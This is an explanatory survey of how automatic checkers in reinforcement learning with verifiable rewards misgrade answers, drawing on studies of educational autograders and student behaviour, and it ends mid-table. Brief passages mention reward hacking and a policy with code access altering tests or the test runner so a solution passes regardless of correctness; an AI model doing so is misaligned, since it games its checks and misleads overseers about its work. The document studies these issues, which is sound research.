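# Grading errors in verifiable reward pipelines and their effects on reasoning behavior

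## How an automatic check becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the attempt with a stored answer or runs it against tests, and the result becomes the reward that training tries to increase. Mathematics and programming are the main subjects, because a number or a working program is easier to check than an essay. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of language-model training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, now depend on RLVR.

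The checker, or verifier, is the program that gives the verdict, and it can be wrong. If the stored answer is 1/2 and a model writes 0.5, a checker that only compares strings of characters will mark a correct response wrong, and nothing else in the basic procedure corrects the mistake.

### One step of training

A training step begins with a problem and its reference answer, which the checker treats as correct. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the problem. These responses, called rollouts, differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The checker finds the final answer in each rollout, compares it with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. An optimizer then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. For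 programming problems, test cases replace the reference answer. Nobody supplies a worked solution, and in the standard form of the method nothing grades the reasoning between question and answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step for its model R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, so the run's 10,400 steps required more than five million verdicts. Human graders could hardly have kept up with that volume, and this is a large part of the method's appeal. Over the run, the model's first-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

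### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other rollouts did. On an easy problem nearly all of them earn it, while on a hard one a single success is worth a good deal more. Training algorithms therefore convert each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far it lies above or below what one would expect. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second model and uses the average of the group, meaning all the rollouts for one problem. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

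Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update acts on the reasoning, the final answer and the notation of that answer all together.

Suppose that the policy writes eight rollouts, four of them correct, and that the checker makes no mistakes. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. This calculation of the standard deviation divides by the group size, as the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does; software that divides by seven instead would give about ±0.94. The normalized values do not depend on the scale of the rewards. *DAPO*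 (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, and the same eight rollouts would still get +1 and −1.

The numbers become lopsided when successes are rare. With one correct rollout in eight, that rollout gets about +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones about −0.38. The verdict on that one rollout then accounts for much of the update, even if it is mistaken. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division by s because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight GRPO gives a small gain in success rate as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rollouts that succeed. The weight is 2 when half succeed and about 3 when one in eight does, and it grows without limit as p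 approaches 0 or 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and weights such gains equally.

If all eight rewards are the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programmers usually add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group then does nothing to improve the policy on that problem. This happens when every rollout passes or when every rollout fails, which makes an all-wrong group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update comes from the spread of rewards within the group, not from the number of wrong rollouts. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. With this step added to its other changes, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50 points.

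A model may be able to solve a problem even when every rollout in a group is graded wrong. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with eight rollouts per problem and examined 218 hard problems that had received no reward in at least one of five training runs. When they sampled 128 responses to each, 116 of the problems had at least one success. Bad luck in sampling can explain such cases, but a checker that rejects every correct rollout in a group has the same effect on the update, and it is impossible to tell from the rewards alone which happened.

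### Counting wrong verdicts

A checker can reject a correct response, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. "Correct" usually refers only to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi observe that this is a choice, since a designer who wants to reward valid reasoning would also count accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps as a false positive.

The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 responses from a fairly strong model.

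| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 810 | 90 (false negatives) | 900 |
| Response is wrong | 2 (false positives) | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 812 | 188 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 2 of 100, or 2 percent. (Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's J, which measures how well the checker separates right from wrong responses.) Many studies report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 810 of 812, or 99.8 percent. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. Recall and the false-negative rate add up to one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues,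 2025) reports an average recall of 86 percent for rule-based checkers of mathematics, which means a false-negative rate of 14 percent.

The share of rejected responses that were correct is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate. The checker rejected 188 responses, of which 90 were correct, so this share is 48 percent. The false-negative rate divides the same 90 by the number of correct responses. If the same checker, with the same two error rates, graded 1,000 responses from a weak model that gets only 100 right, it would reject 10 correct responses and 882 wrong ones, and the share of rejections that were correct would fall to about 1 percent. Precision would also fall, to 83 percent, because the checker would accept 90 correct responses and 18 wrong ones. Both figures depend on how often the model is right, so neither can describe a checker by itself.

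Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, re-examined 226,000 responses that one checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them, or 38.5 percent, were correct. Their abstract mistakenly presents this as a share of all model-generated responses, but they had sampled over a million, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. If the checker rightly accepted most of the remainder, its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejected, was around a tenth, which is still large.

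### Where the errors enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter the training loop. One is the reference answer. If it is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts any response that makes the same mistake. If it lists only one of several acceptable answers, the checker rejects the others.

Errors also arise when the checker extracts the final answer from a long response. DeepSeek told its model to put the answer in a specified format, such as a box. For a set of school word problems, *Tulu 3* took the final number in each response as the answer. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the checker reads the text between a pair of answer tags and requires an exact match. Any of these rules can fail a correct response that puts its answer somewhere else. Many pipelines also cut off and penalize responses that run too long. *DAPO* reports that this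 can penalize sound reasoning for its length alone, and that the model's AIME score rose from 30 to 36 points when truncated responses were left out of the update.

Comparing answers can also introduce grading errors. Huang and colleagues note that a set of rules may fail to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. One way to reduce such errors is to change the problems, as the *DAPO* team did by converting its answers to integers. Where an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c. This makes parsing errors rarer, but different answers can now share a sum, as (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √5)/1 both give 8. In programming, a test suite checks the output, and it passes any program that handles the tested inputs, even if the program fails on others.

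Finally, grading errors can arise when the policy has access to the checker. A policy that writes and runs code may be able to alter the tests or the program that runs them. If it does, its solution can pass whether or not it works.

### Why laboratories chose rules

Before RLVR, developers mostly scored responses with a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences. GRPO itself started with a learned reward, which *DeepSeekMath* used to score mathematical solutions. The paper warned that nobody can ensure a reliable signal in very complex tasks, citing a carefully annotated dataset in which about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The larger worry was reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* gave reward hacking and the computation needed for retraining as reasons for keeping neural reward models out of reasoning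 training. It still used them for general tasks such as helpfulness, where it had no rule to apply, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second stage of reinforcement learning. The *Tulu 3* team had tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward and found that the results became noisier.

Rules looked safer because a response that satisfies a strict rule is almost always right. The three rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had precision above 99 percent. Rules work less well as answers become more complicated, and developers have since gone back to using language models to compare responses with reference answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

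A checker strict enough to reject wrong answers also rejects right answers written in an unexpected notation. Some pressure on form is deliberate. R1-Zero, for example, earned a separate format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing its reasoning in the designated tags. False negatives add unintended pressure on form. If a checker always accepts 1/2 and rejects 0.5, and both appear in one group, two equally correct rollouts get advantages of opposite sign, and the rollout that ends in 0.5 gets the same advantage as one that ends in 7. The policy can then earn more reward either by solving more problems or by writing its existing solutions in the form the checker accepts.

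The central question is whether such systematic rejection, which recurs because it depends on a property of the response, teaches models to conform to a format at the expense of being right. Conformity alone would not show this, because a model that learns to write 1/2 instead of 0.5 has lost no mathematical ability, and its later correct answers will at least get credit. The change is harmful if it displaces learning that would have produced more correct answers, or if it makes the model worse at problems it could already solve.

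## Wrong verdicts in educational autograding, and how students respond

Teachers dealt with wrong machine verdicts long before anyone used them to train language models. Computers have graded programming assignments since the 1960s (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*), and they now also mark algebra homework, short written answers and scanned exams. Education researchers have recorded how these graders go wrong. They have also followed students after a wrong verdict, which gives some evidence on whether it changes what students know or only how they write.

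The errors below recur across very different systems, and the checkers used in RLVR make most of them too.

| Error | Wrong verdict | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Form error | Rejects a correct answer | The answer is equivalent to the expected one but has a different form |
| Entry error | Rejects a correct answer | The grader misreads what the student typed, wrote or attached |
| Wording error | Rejects a correct answer | The answer uses valid words that rarely appeared in the correct answers behind the grader |
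| Unstated requirement | Rejects a correct answer | The grader demands something that the assignment left open |
| Surface match | Accepts a wrong answer | The answer shares words or symbols with a correct one but not its meaning |
| Thin testing | Accepts a wrong answer | No test exercises the fault |
| Reference bias | Accepts a wrong answer | A grader that has seen the expected answer reads it into the response |
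| Faulty key | Either | The reference answer, the rubric or the human marks behind the grader are wrong |

### Correct answers that graders reject

Homework systems for algebra have the most developed defenses against form errors. In STACK, an open-source system created by the mathematician Chris Sangwin, a computer algebra program compares the student's answer with the teacher's. The usual test subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, the answers are equivalent, so a student can write x(x + 2) where the teacher wrote x² + 2x. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that, for expressions built from a fairly ordinary set of functions, no algorithm can always decide whether an expression equals zero. A system that never accepts a wrong answer must therefore reject some correct ones, although this seldom happens with school exercises.

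Equivalence is sometimes the wrong standard. A student asked to expand (x + 1)² could retype the expression and pass an equivalence test. STACK lets the teacher add tests of form, such as whether the answer is expanded, factored or in lowest terms. The unexpanded answer then correctly fails. Rejecting an equivalent answer is an error only when the question didn't ask for a particular form.

STACK also checks syntax before marking, which keeps many entry errors from affecting the grade. The system displays the student's entry in ordinary mathematical notation, so someone who meant 1/(2x) but typed 1/2*x can see the difference and correct it. If a bracket is missing, the student gets a message and loses no marks. Teachers can handle some requirements about the form of an answer in the same way. For example, a teacher who wants exact fractions can have the system return a decimal as invalid,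 so the student learns about the requirement before losing marks. A reward checker that returns only pass or fail has no equivalent step.

Students can lose marks for errors in how they enter an answer. Zhang, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Short Math Answer Grading via In-context Meta-learning*, trained a language model to score written mathematics answers from 0 to 4. One question showed a child's collection of butterfly stickers and asked for a division sentence, and the most common correct response was 15/3=5. The model took marks off a response that spelled "equals" as "eques", though the human grader had understood it. It could not handle answers submitted as attachments. It also marked down a response that began "I think that it is", which is closer to a form error because those words did not change the mathematics.

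In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, Grabowski (2026) studied exams on which students write each answer as a single capital letter in a printed table. An older image-recognition system had trouble when students wrote a letter above its cell instead of inside it. In one exam, it assigned such a letter to the wrong column, which also displaced every answer after it. Crossed-out letters and cursive handwriting also caused failures. Grabowski looked at 229 answers that this system misread and a newer language model read correctly. The older system had found no letter at all for 92 of them.

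Errors caused by wording are typical of short-answer graders. Hsu and colleagues studied one used in an introductory programming course of about 600 students at the University of Illinois. Students read a few lines of Python and explained in plain English what the code did. For each question, a statistical model added up weights for the single words and pairs of adjacent words in the response. It had learned these weights from answers marked by people. The grader had a false-negative rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 15 percent. A student could correctly write that a function "returns whether x is odd or even" and fail because the answer contained the conflicting words "odd" and "even". Another could fail for writing "largest variable" instead of "largest number" because few earlier students had used that phrase.

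Better training examples reduce such errors. The course had first trained its grader on answers that teaching assistants and senior students made up, including plausible wrong ones. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that retraining on real homework answers raised accuracy on an exam from 83.4 to 88.8 percent. The teaching assistants and senior students knew the course well, but they were only moderately good at predicting how beginners would write.

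Unstated requirements are mostly a problem in programming, where assignments rarely specify every detail. Suppose students have to store numbers in a binary search tree, which puts smaller values on the left branch and larger values on the right. If the assignment doesn't mention duplicates, students can put them on either side. A test that requires them on the left will reject reasonable solutions that put them on the right.

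Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, ran into this problem when they tried to strengthen their own grading. In their accelerated introductory course, students submitted tests along with their programs, and the instructors wanted to use those tests to catch bugs that their own tests had missed. A common safeguard is to keep only the student test suites that accept the instructor's solution. This filter was weak because a suite can require an arbitrary choice that the instructor also happened to make. Wrenn and colleagues therefore wrote two to seven more correct solutions per assignment, deliberately making different choices in them, and kept only the suites that accepted all of them. The table shows the share of student programs that each method labeled faulty.

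| Assignment | Instructor's tests alone | With student suites that accept one correct solution | With student suites that accept several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document comparison | 34% | 98% | 46% |
| Recommendation system | 35% | 97% | 35% |
| File system commands | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| MapReduce (a method of data processing) | 28% | 89% | 57% |

Nearly every program for the recommendation system failed with the weak filter, but 35 percent failed with the stricter one, so most of the programs rejected under the weak filter were correct. The last column is still an estimate, because it depends on whether the instructors thought of every choice the assignment left open.

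### Wrong answers that graders accept

In the same experiment, the instructors' tests for the MapReduce assignment caught only about half of the programs that the fuller method labeled faulty. Wrenn and colleagues had refined these tests over several years and assumed that they were thorough. Students whose faulty programs passed got no hint that anything was wrong. A student who wrote a test for a bug that the instructors had missed could even lose marks, because the grading treated any disagreement with the instructors as a mistake.

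*Diagnosability, Adequacy & Size* (Clegg, McMinn and Fraser, 2022) uses a small example to show how the grade for the same faulty program can depend on the tests. A function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. If the only test compares 3 with 2, the function passes and gets 100 percent. Adding a second test with the numbers in the other order lowers the grade to 50 percent. If there are two tests and each tries both orders, both fail and the grade is zero.

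Clegg and colleagues then measured how much this matters for real coursework. They took students' programs for five Java classes, assembled many different test suites from a pool of valid tests, and graded each program with every suite. A single program's grade had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. An earlier experiment by Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020), in *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises*, found less variation, about 3 points, but its programs each had only one artificial fault. Grades varied most with small suites. For one class in that experiment, the standard deviation was about 9.5 points with ten tests and 2.6 points with a hundred.

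Full coverage, meaning that the tests run every line of the program, is at best a minimum standard for a test suite, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Higher coverage helps, but in the 2022 study it accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in how far a grade strayed from the program's median. The suite's ability to catch faults in other students' programs accounted for about 5 percent. All seven properties that the researchers measured, including the number of tests, together accounted for a quarter.

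Graders that compare text can give credit to wrong answers that resemble correct ones. On the sticker question, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 5/3=15 and 15\*5=3 too high. Both equations are false but contain the same numbers as the correct 15/3=5. The grader's design probably contributed. Along with each response, the model received up to 25 scored answers to the same question. The researchers explain that this reduces scoring to a search for similar answers, but a false equation can look almost identical to a true one. The Illinois grader had a similar weakness with sentences. It could relate only adjacent words, so it could not detect when a "not" near the start of a sentence reversed the meaning of everything after it. It also did not penalize false statements whose words carried no negative weight.

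The human marks that an automatic grader relies on can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used 141,612 responses marked by 891 people. On some questions, every response had received full marks, including "I do not know". Elsewhere, markers had given identical responses different scores. The researchers changed 2,130 of these inconsistent scores to the highest score given to the same text. This made the data consistent, but where the highest score was a mistake, it spread the mistake to every copy of the response.

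A rubric can also leave out legitimate solutions. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes an exam at ETH Zurich for which the instructor and a teaching assistant marked about the first twenty papers for each problem together. They logged alternative solutions as they turned up, so that later students who took the same route got the same points. An automatic grader with a fixed key has no such procedure unless someone builds one.

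### What language models change

General-purpose language models can interpret an answer instead of comparing its characters, which removes many form and entry errors. Cvengros and Kortemeyer gave OpenAI's o4-mini images of the rubric and of exam pages from 296 students, covering 13,616 problem parts. Its marks agreed closely with those of human graders on written explanations and chemical equations, but were less reliable on calculations and on tasks that required drawing or graphs. The study ran alongside normal grading and did not affect students' results. Cvengros and Kortemeyer conclude that people still need to review selected answers.

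Grabowski is more optimistic, though about a much narrower task. His system only has to read single letters, because the exam format reduces each student's work to a coded answer. On 61 exams with 3,141 answers, the preferred model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read 98.4 percent correctly. It marked 14 correct answers wrong, a false-negative rate of 0.58 percent. Under a sample grading scale, three of the 61 exams would have received a grade one step too low, and four a grade that was too high.

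The low false-negative rate depended on showing the model the expected letters. Without them, Gemini rejected 52 correct answers and accepted one wrong one, and twelve exams would have lost a grade step. With them, it rejected 14 correct answers and accepted 11 wrong ones, which is a reasonable trade. Other models accepted far more wrong answers when shown the letters. The false-negative rate of xAI's Grok-4.3 fell from 10 to 1.6 percent, but the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 1 to 193, about a quarter of all the wrong answers in the exams. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that number rose from 5 to 80. This is reference bias, and it is a problem for anyone who grades with a language model, because comparing a response with a reference answer normally means showing the model both.

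Grabowski regards accepting a wrong answer as lenient at worst, since the student loses no points. He expects the harmful errors to be found, because students can check their results and complain about a lower grade. This view is defensible for a final exam but less so for homework, where students are supposed to learn from the verdict.

### What a wrong verdict does to learning

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, with students from a later run of the Illinois programming course. Their analysis covers 36 people who completed an online survey and 29 who worked through similar questions in an interview. Participants first explained several pieces of code. After each answer they saw a verdict and some model answers, much as in their homework. To produce enough errors, the researchers set two questions to accept every answer and two to reject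 every answer, and told participants only at the end. Participants then explained slightly altered versions of the same code, for instance with "less than" changed to "greater than". They got no feedback on these answers but earned a small payment for each correct one.

The researchers could not control who answered incorrectly, so the experiment was not fully randomized. They used statistical models to adjust for factors such as the question, the participant's confidence and the grade the participant expected in the course. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer in the second round.

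| First answer | Verdict | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rejected | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong | Accepted (false positive) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Correct | Accepted | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Correct | Rejected (false negative) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

False positives cut the odds of success (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 42 percent in the interviews and 64 percent in the survey. The main reason is that students did not notice them. In the survey, participants recognized a wrong answer as wrong 75 percent of the time when the grader had rejected it, but only 20 percent of the time when the grader had accepted it. They also spent less time on the feedback after an acceptance. Some interviewees did read the model answers but saw a superficial likeness to their own and agreed with the grader. Those who recognized their mistake showed no significant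 harm from the false positive. Of the 91 wrong second answers that followed false positives, 55 repeated the original mistake or added new ones.

False positives misled stronger students too. In the survey, a false positive lowered the chance of a correct second answer from 45 to 19 percent among students who expected an A, and from 24 to 11 percent among the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers and so more willing to believe the grader, although the weaker students also started from a lower rate and so had less room to drop.

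The results for false negatives are less consistent. In the survey they cut the chance of a correct second answer nearly in half, while in the interviews they had no significant effect. The survey estimate is based on only 19 false negatives, so its exact size deserves little weight. The students' later answers are more informative. Across both groups, 23 false negatives preceded a wrong second answer, and in 22 of these cases the student still understood the code. Usually they had reworded their explanation and made it too vague to meet the course's standards. One interviewee, after seeing a correct answer rejected, decided that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary. The course required students to specify the input, and the student later lost credit for leaving it out.

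This is the closest parallel in the education studies to a model that sacrifices correctness to conform to its checker. The students still understood the material, but they reworded their answers and made them worse because they had to guess what the grader objected to. If the grader had consistently rewarded one acceptable wording, they might have found it without making their answers worse.

Interviewees had to explain why they thought each answer was right or wrong. Li and colleagues propose that the interviews turned out differently because this reflection protected the interviewees. The study did not test that explanation directly, but it did rule out a simpler one, since neither the time spent on feedback nor success in spotting the false negative accounted for the harm in the survey.

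Younger students show the same unequal response to the two kinds of error. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues had eighth graders write essays about the physics of a roller coaster. A program checked each essay for six key ideas and told the students which ones seemed to be missing. The researchers checked its verdicts on 60 first drafts and found 67 false positives (missing ideas marked as present) and 24 false negatives (present ideas marked as missing). By these counts, it caught 45 percent of the missing ideas and wrongly marked 11 percent of the present ones as missing. When the students revised, they worked on the idea in question after 22 of the 24 false negatives but only 15 of the 67 false positives. Students who ignored more of the false positives did not score significantly lower on a later physics test, but only 34 students had complete data,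 which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Writing for the grader

Students also form theories about how a grader works and write their answers accordingly. Hsu and colleagues surveyed 49 students in the Illinois course and interviewed 22 more. Over three quarters believed the grader looked for keywords, which was roughly right but left out a lot. Few knew that the grader had learned from past students' answers, and only one interviewee suggested that certain expressions might count against an answer.

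Most interviewees worked out their theories by comparing their own answers with the model answers shown after each attempt. Thirteen of the 22 learned to imitate those answers or to look for patterns in what the grader accepted. Half the interviewees thought the grader was more likely to accept technical terms, so that "concatenate" was safer than "combine words". Four tried to memorize model answers or their keywords in case the same question came up again. Some of this is harmless, since learning a subject includes learning its vocabulary. But seven interviewees, one of whom described the homework as "just a guessing game", resented the time they spent trying to get the grader to accept their answers when they felt they already understood the code.

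Students who misunderstood how the autograder worked could lower their own scores. One student believed that any answer with enough keywords would pass, so they wrote long answers to include as many as possible. Some words actually had negative weights, and longer answers usually scored lower. The student noticed that the strategy worked only some of the time but did not know why.

Students also overestimated how often the grader rejected correct answers, guessing 48 percent on average when the true figure was 10 percent. Their average guess for false positives, 17 percent, was close to the true 15 percent, yet most interviewees had never thought about such errors until the researchers raised them. A student who believes that half of all correct answers fail has more reason to keep rewording an answer than to reconsider its content. Students who gave higher estimates were also more likely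 to call the grader unfair. The instructor had already set the grader to accept more doubtful answers, believing that false negatives did more harm to the course. Li and colleagues later recommended the opposite for homework, because false positives left misunderstandings uncorrected.

### Repeated attempts and reliance on the grader

One remedy for false negatives is to let students try again. Azad and colleagues gave students three attempts at full credit on a midterm exam question and told them the verdict after each one. The grader rejected some correct first answers, but every student affected eventually got credit, nearly three quarters of them on the second try. A few of these students received credit for a later answer that was wrong.

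Allowing more attempts also greatly increased false positives. Among students who never submitted a correct answer, the share who got credit rose from 14.9 percent with one attempt to 32.9 percent with three. This is roughly what chance would produce, since three independent attempts with a 14.9 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 38 percent of the time. Students who did know the answer gained much less from extra attempts, with their success rate rising from 93.2 to 97.7 percent.

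Azad and colleagues found that after a rejection, some students reworded the same answer and others submitted one with a different meaning. Rewording was more common when the rejected answer had been correct (57 percent) than when it had been wrong (42 percent), so students seem to have had some sense of whether they were right. That sense was far from reliable, though, and many abandoned a correct answer for a different one. The researchers suggest allowing two attempts and deducting 10 to 30 percent from credit earned on the second. They add that a single attempt with a more lenient grader might work better still.

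Appeals did little to help find the remaining errors. After the three attempts, 203 students still had no credit. Four of the 69 who asked for human review had been right, compared with three of the 134 who did not ask, and the difference in rates is not statistically significant. Appeals may have been good for morale, but correcting only the cases that students complained about would have missed three of the seven students wrongly denied credit. This is a problem for Grabowski's plan to rely on complaints, although checking whether a machine misread a letter is much easier than judging whether a sentence explains a piece of code.

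When submitting takes little effort, students may rely on the grader instead of checking their own work. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, saw this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Teams would change their code, submit it and wait for the score instead of writing their own tests. The researchers described them as "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". The course already made students wait twelve hours between grade requests, but the problem persisted.

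The next term, the instructors penalized any submission that lowered a team's score. They permanently deducted half of each drop from the final grade, except for the team's worst drop. The average number of submissions per team fell from 8.96 to 4.62, and the share that lowered a score fell from 8.5 to 2 percent. The difference in average submissions probably overstates the change, because the earlier figure includes times when students saved their work without asking for a grade. The instructors also removed the twelve-hour wait and the marks for test coverage, so the penalty was not the only difference between the terms.

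About a third of the students who felt the penalty had influenced them said they tested their own code more. The median grade barely changed, from 97 to 96 percent, but the average fell from 92 to 82, which suggests a minority of teams did much worse. One team reported missing the deadline because it had put off submitting for too long. Twelve others stopped once they reached 90 to 95 percent because they thought another attempt was not worth the risk.

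## How checkers of mathematical answers go wrong

A checker of mathematical answers receives a long free-text response, has to find the answer in it, and returns a pass or a fail. Nearly all the grading errors known from education can occur in this process.

### From response to verdict

Suppose a question asks for the probability that the sum of two dice is divisible by three, and the reference answer is 1/3. A rollout counts the outcomes correctly and ends with "The probability is 12/36."

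The checker first has to extract the answer. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used a fairly typical procedure. It takes the contents of the last box, the frame that models put around a final answer in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "answer is", and if that is missing too, it takes the last line that is not empty. The dice rollout contains neither a box nor the phrase, so the checker extracts the whole sentence. A rule that takes the final number might return 36. Either way, the checker has misread a correct answer, which is an entry error. Gupta and Joshi, citing *Tulu 3*, note that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

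If extraction goes well, it yields 12/36. The checker then normalizes this string by removing differences that should not matter. It might delete spaces and dollar signs and replace the various LaTeX commands for a fraction with a single one. The checker has to normalize enough to prevent form errors without destroying content. A rule that drops units lets "3 hours" match a reference of 3, but it also creates a surface match between "3 minutes" and "3 hours". A rule that deletes commas handles 10,000 correctly but turns the two solutions 1,3 into 13.

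The last step is to compare the extracted answer with the reference answer. The simplest method compares the strings character by character, so it rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. Numeric comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts 12/36 because the two values differ by no more than a set tolerance, but it doesn't work on intervals or formulas that contain x. Symbolic comparison, which the homework system STACK uses, subtracts one answer from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. It works on both formulas and numbers, provided a parser can turn the strings into expressions. Many checkers try these methods in turn and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. This rejects fewer correct answers than any single method would, but it also accepts every wrong answer that any of the methods accepts.

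The parser is often at fault. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives several examples of errors by Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face that relies on the Python algebra library SymPy. In one, the reference was a probability density containing the factor 1/(1 + v²), and the checker rejected a response that had 1/(v² + 1) and the word "for" before the condition u > 0. The paper attributes the rejection to the order and layout of the terms, but algebra software handles reordering easily, so the parser may well have failed on the extra word or the condition. In another example, the reference was −4ni with an upright i and the response was −4in with an italic one. In a third, the reference began with the words "The generating function is", while the response gave only the formula and wrote its product over m instead of n, which doesn't change the value.

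### What counts as the same answer

Two answers are equivalent if they stand for the same mathematical object, such as a number, a set or a function, under the conventions of the question. The conventions matter because the same symbols can mean different things in different questions.

| Reference | Response | Are they the same? | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 12/36 | Yes | Arithmetic |
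| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Yes | How to convert units |
| 0.5π | 90° | Yes, if 0.5π is an angle in radians | What the question asks for |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Yes, if the question asks for the possible values of k | Which unknown the interval describes |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | No, but they differ by only 0.005 percent | How precise the answer has to be |

A checker that is given only the two strings cannot settle the last three cases. Huang and colleagues describe a trigonometry question that asked for an acute angle, where the reference was π/4 and a rule-based checker rejected 45°. The degree sign stands for a factor of π/180, which makes the two answers equal. But a normalizer may well have removed the sign, leaving 45 to be compared with about 0.785.

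A question can also require an answer in a particular form. If the dice question requires lowest terms, the checker is right to reject 12/36. Otherwise, rejecting it is an error, because the checker is enforcing a requirement that isn't in the question. Similarly, if a question requires two decimal places, 85.71 is correct and 600/7 is not.

Rounded decimals are harder because the answers really are different, and a tolerance decides how much difference to allow. Most tolerances are relative. With a relative tolerance t, the checker accepts an answer a for a reference r when

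|a − r| ≤ t × |r|

A common value for the relative tolerance t is 0.0001. For a reference answer of 600/7, this allows an error of about 0.0086. The response 85.71 is off by about 0.0043, so it passes. If the reference is 1.27 percent and the response is 1.3 percent, the checker rejects the response because it is off by more than 2 percent of the reference. Xu and colleagues list this pair among their examples of correct answers that checkers reject, but whether 1.3 percent is correct depends on the precision the question asked for.

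Unlike exact equality, a tolerance also lets two values each match a third without matching each other. Under the tolerance above, 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but if the reference is 10,000, the checker rejects 10,002. Whether the checker accepts an answer then depends on which of several close values is stored as the reference.

### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) looked for false negatives without having people judge a checker's rejections, by starting from answers known to be correct. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a space or replacing 1/3 with an unreduced fraction, so any rejection was a false negative. Xin also made rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, so any acceptance was a false positive. Running four checkers on the 43 kinds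 of rewrite produced 307,420 verdicts.

The audit separates defects from deliberate limits. Xin listed the kinds of input each checker claims to handle and counted a rejection as a defect only if the input was of a listed kind. For example, a program that compares bare answers can reject an answer that is still inside a box without being defective, since another program should have removed the box. Xin acknowledges that making these lists takes judgment.

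Within these limits, the checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of equivalent rewrites. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but each checker's rate leaves out anything outside that checker's stated scope, so two of the checkers were scored on fewer rewrites. The last column here uses the paper's counts to add the missing rewrites back.

| Checker | Accepted, within its stated scope | Accepted, out of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
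|---|---|---|
| String normalizer used with DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | about 87% |
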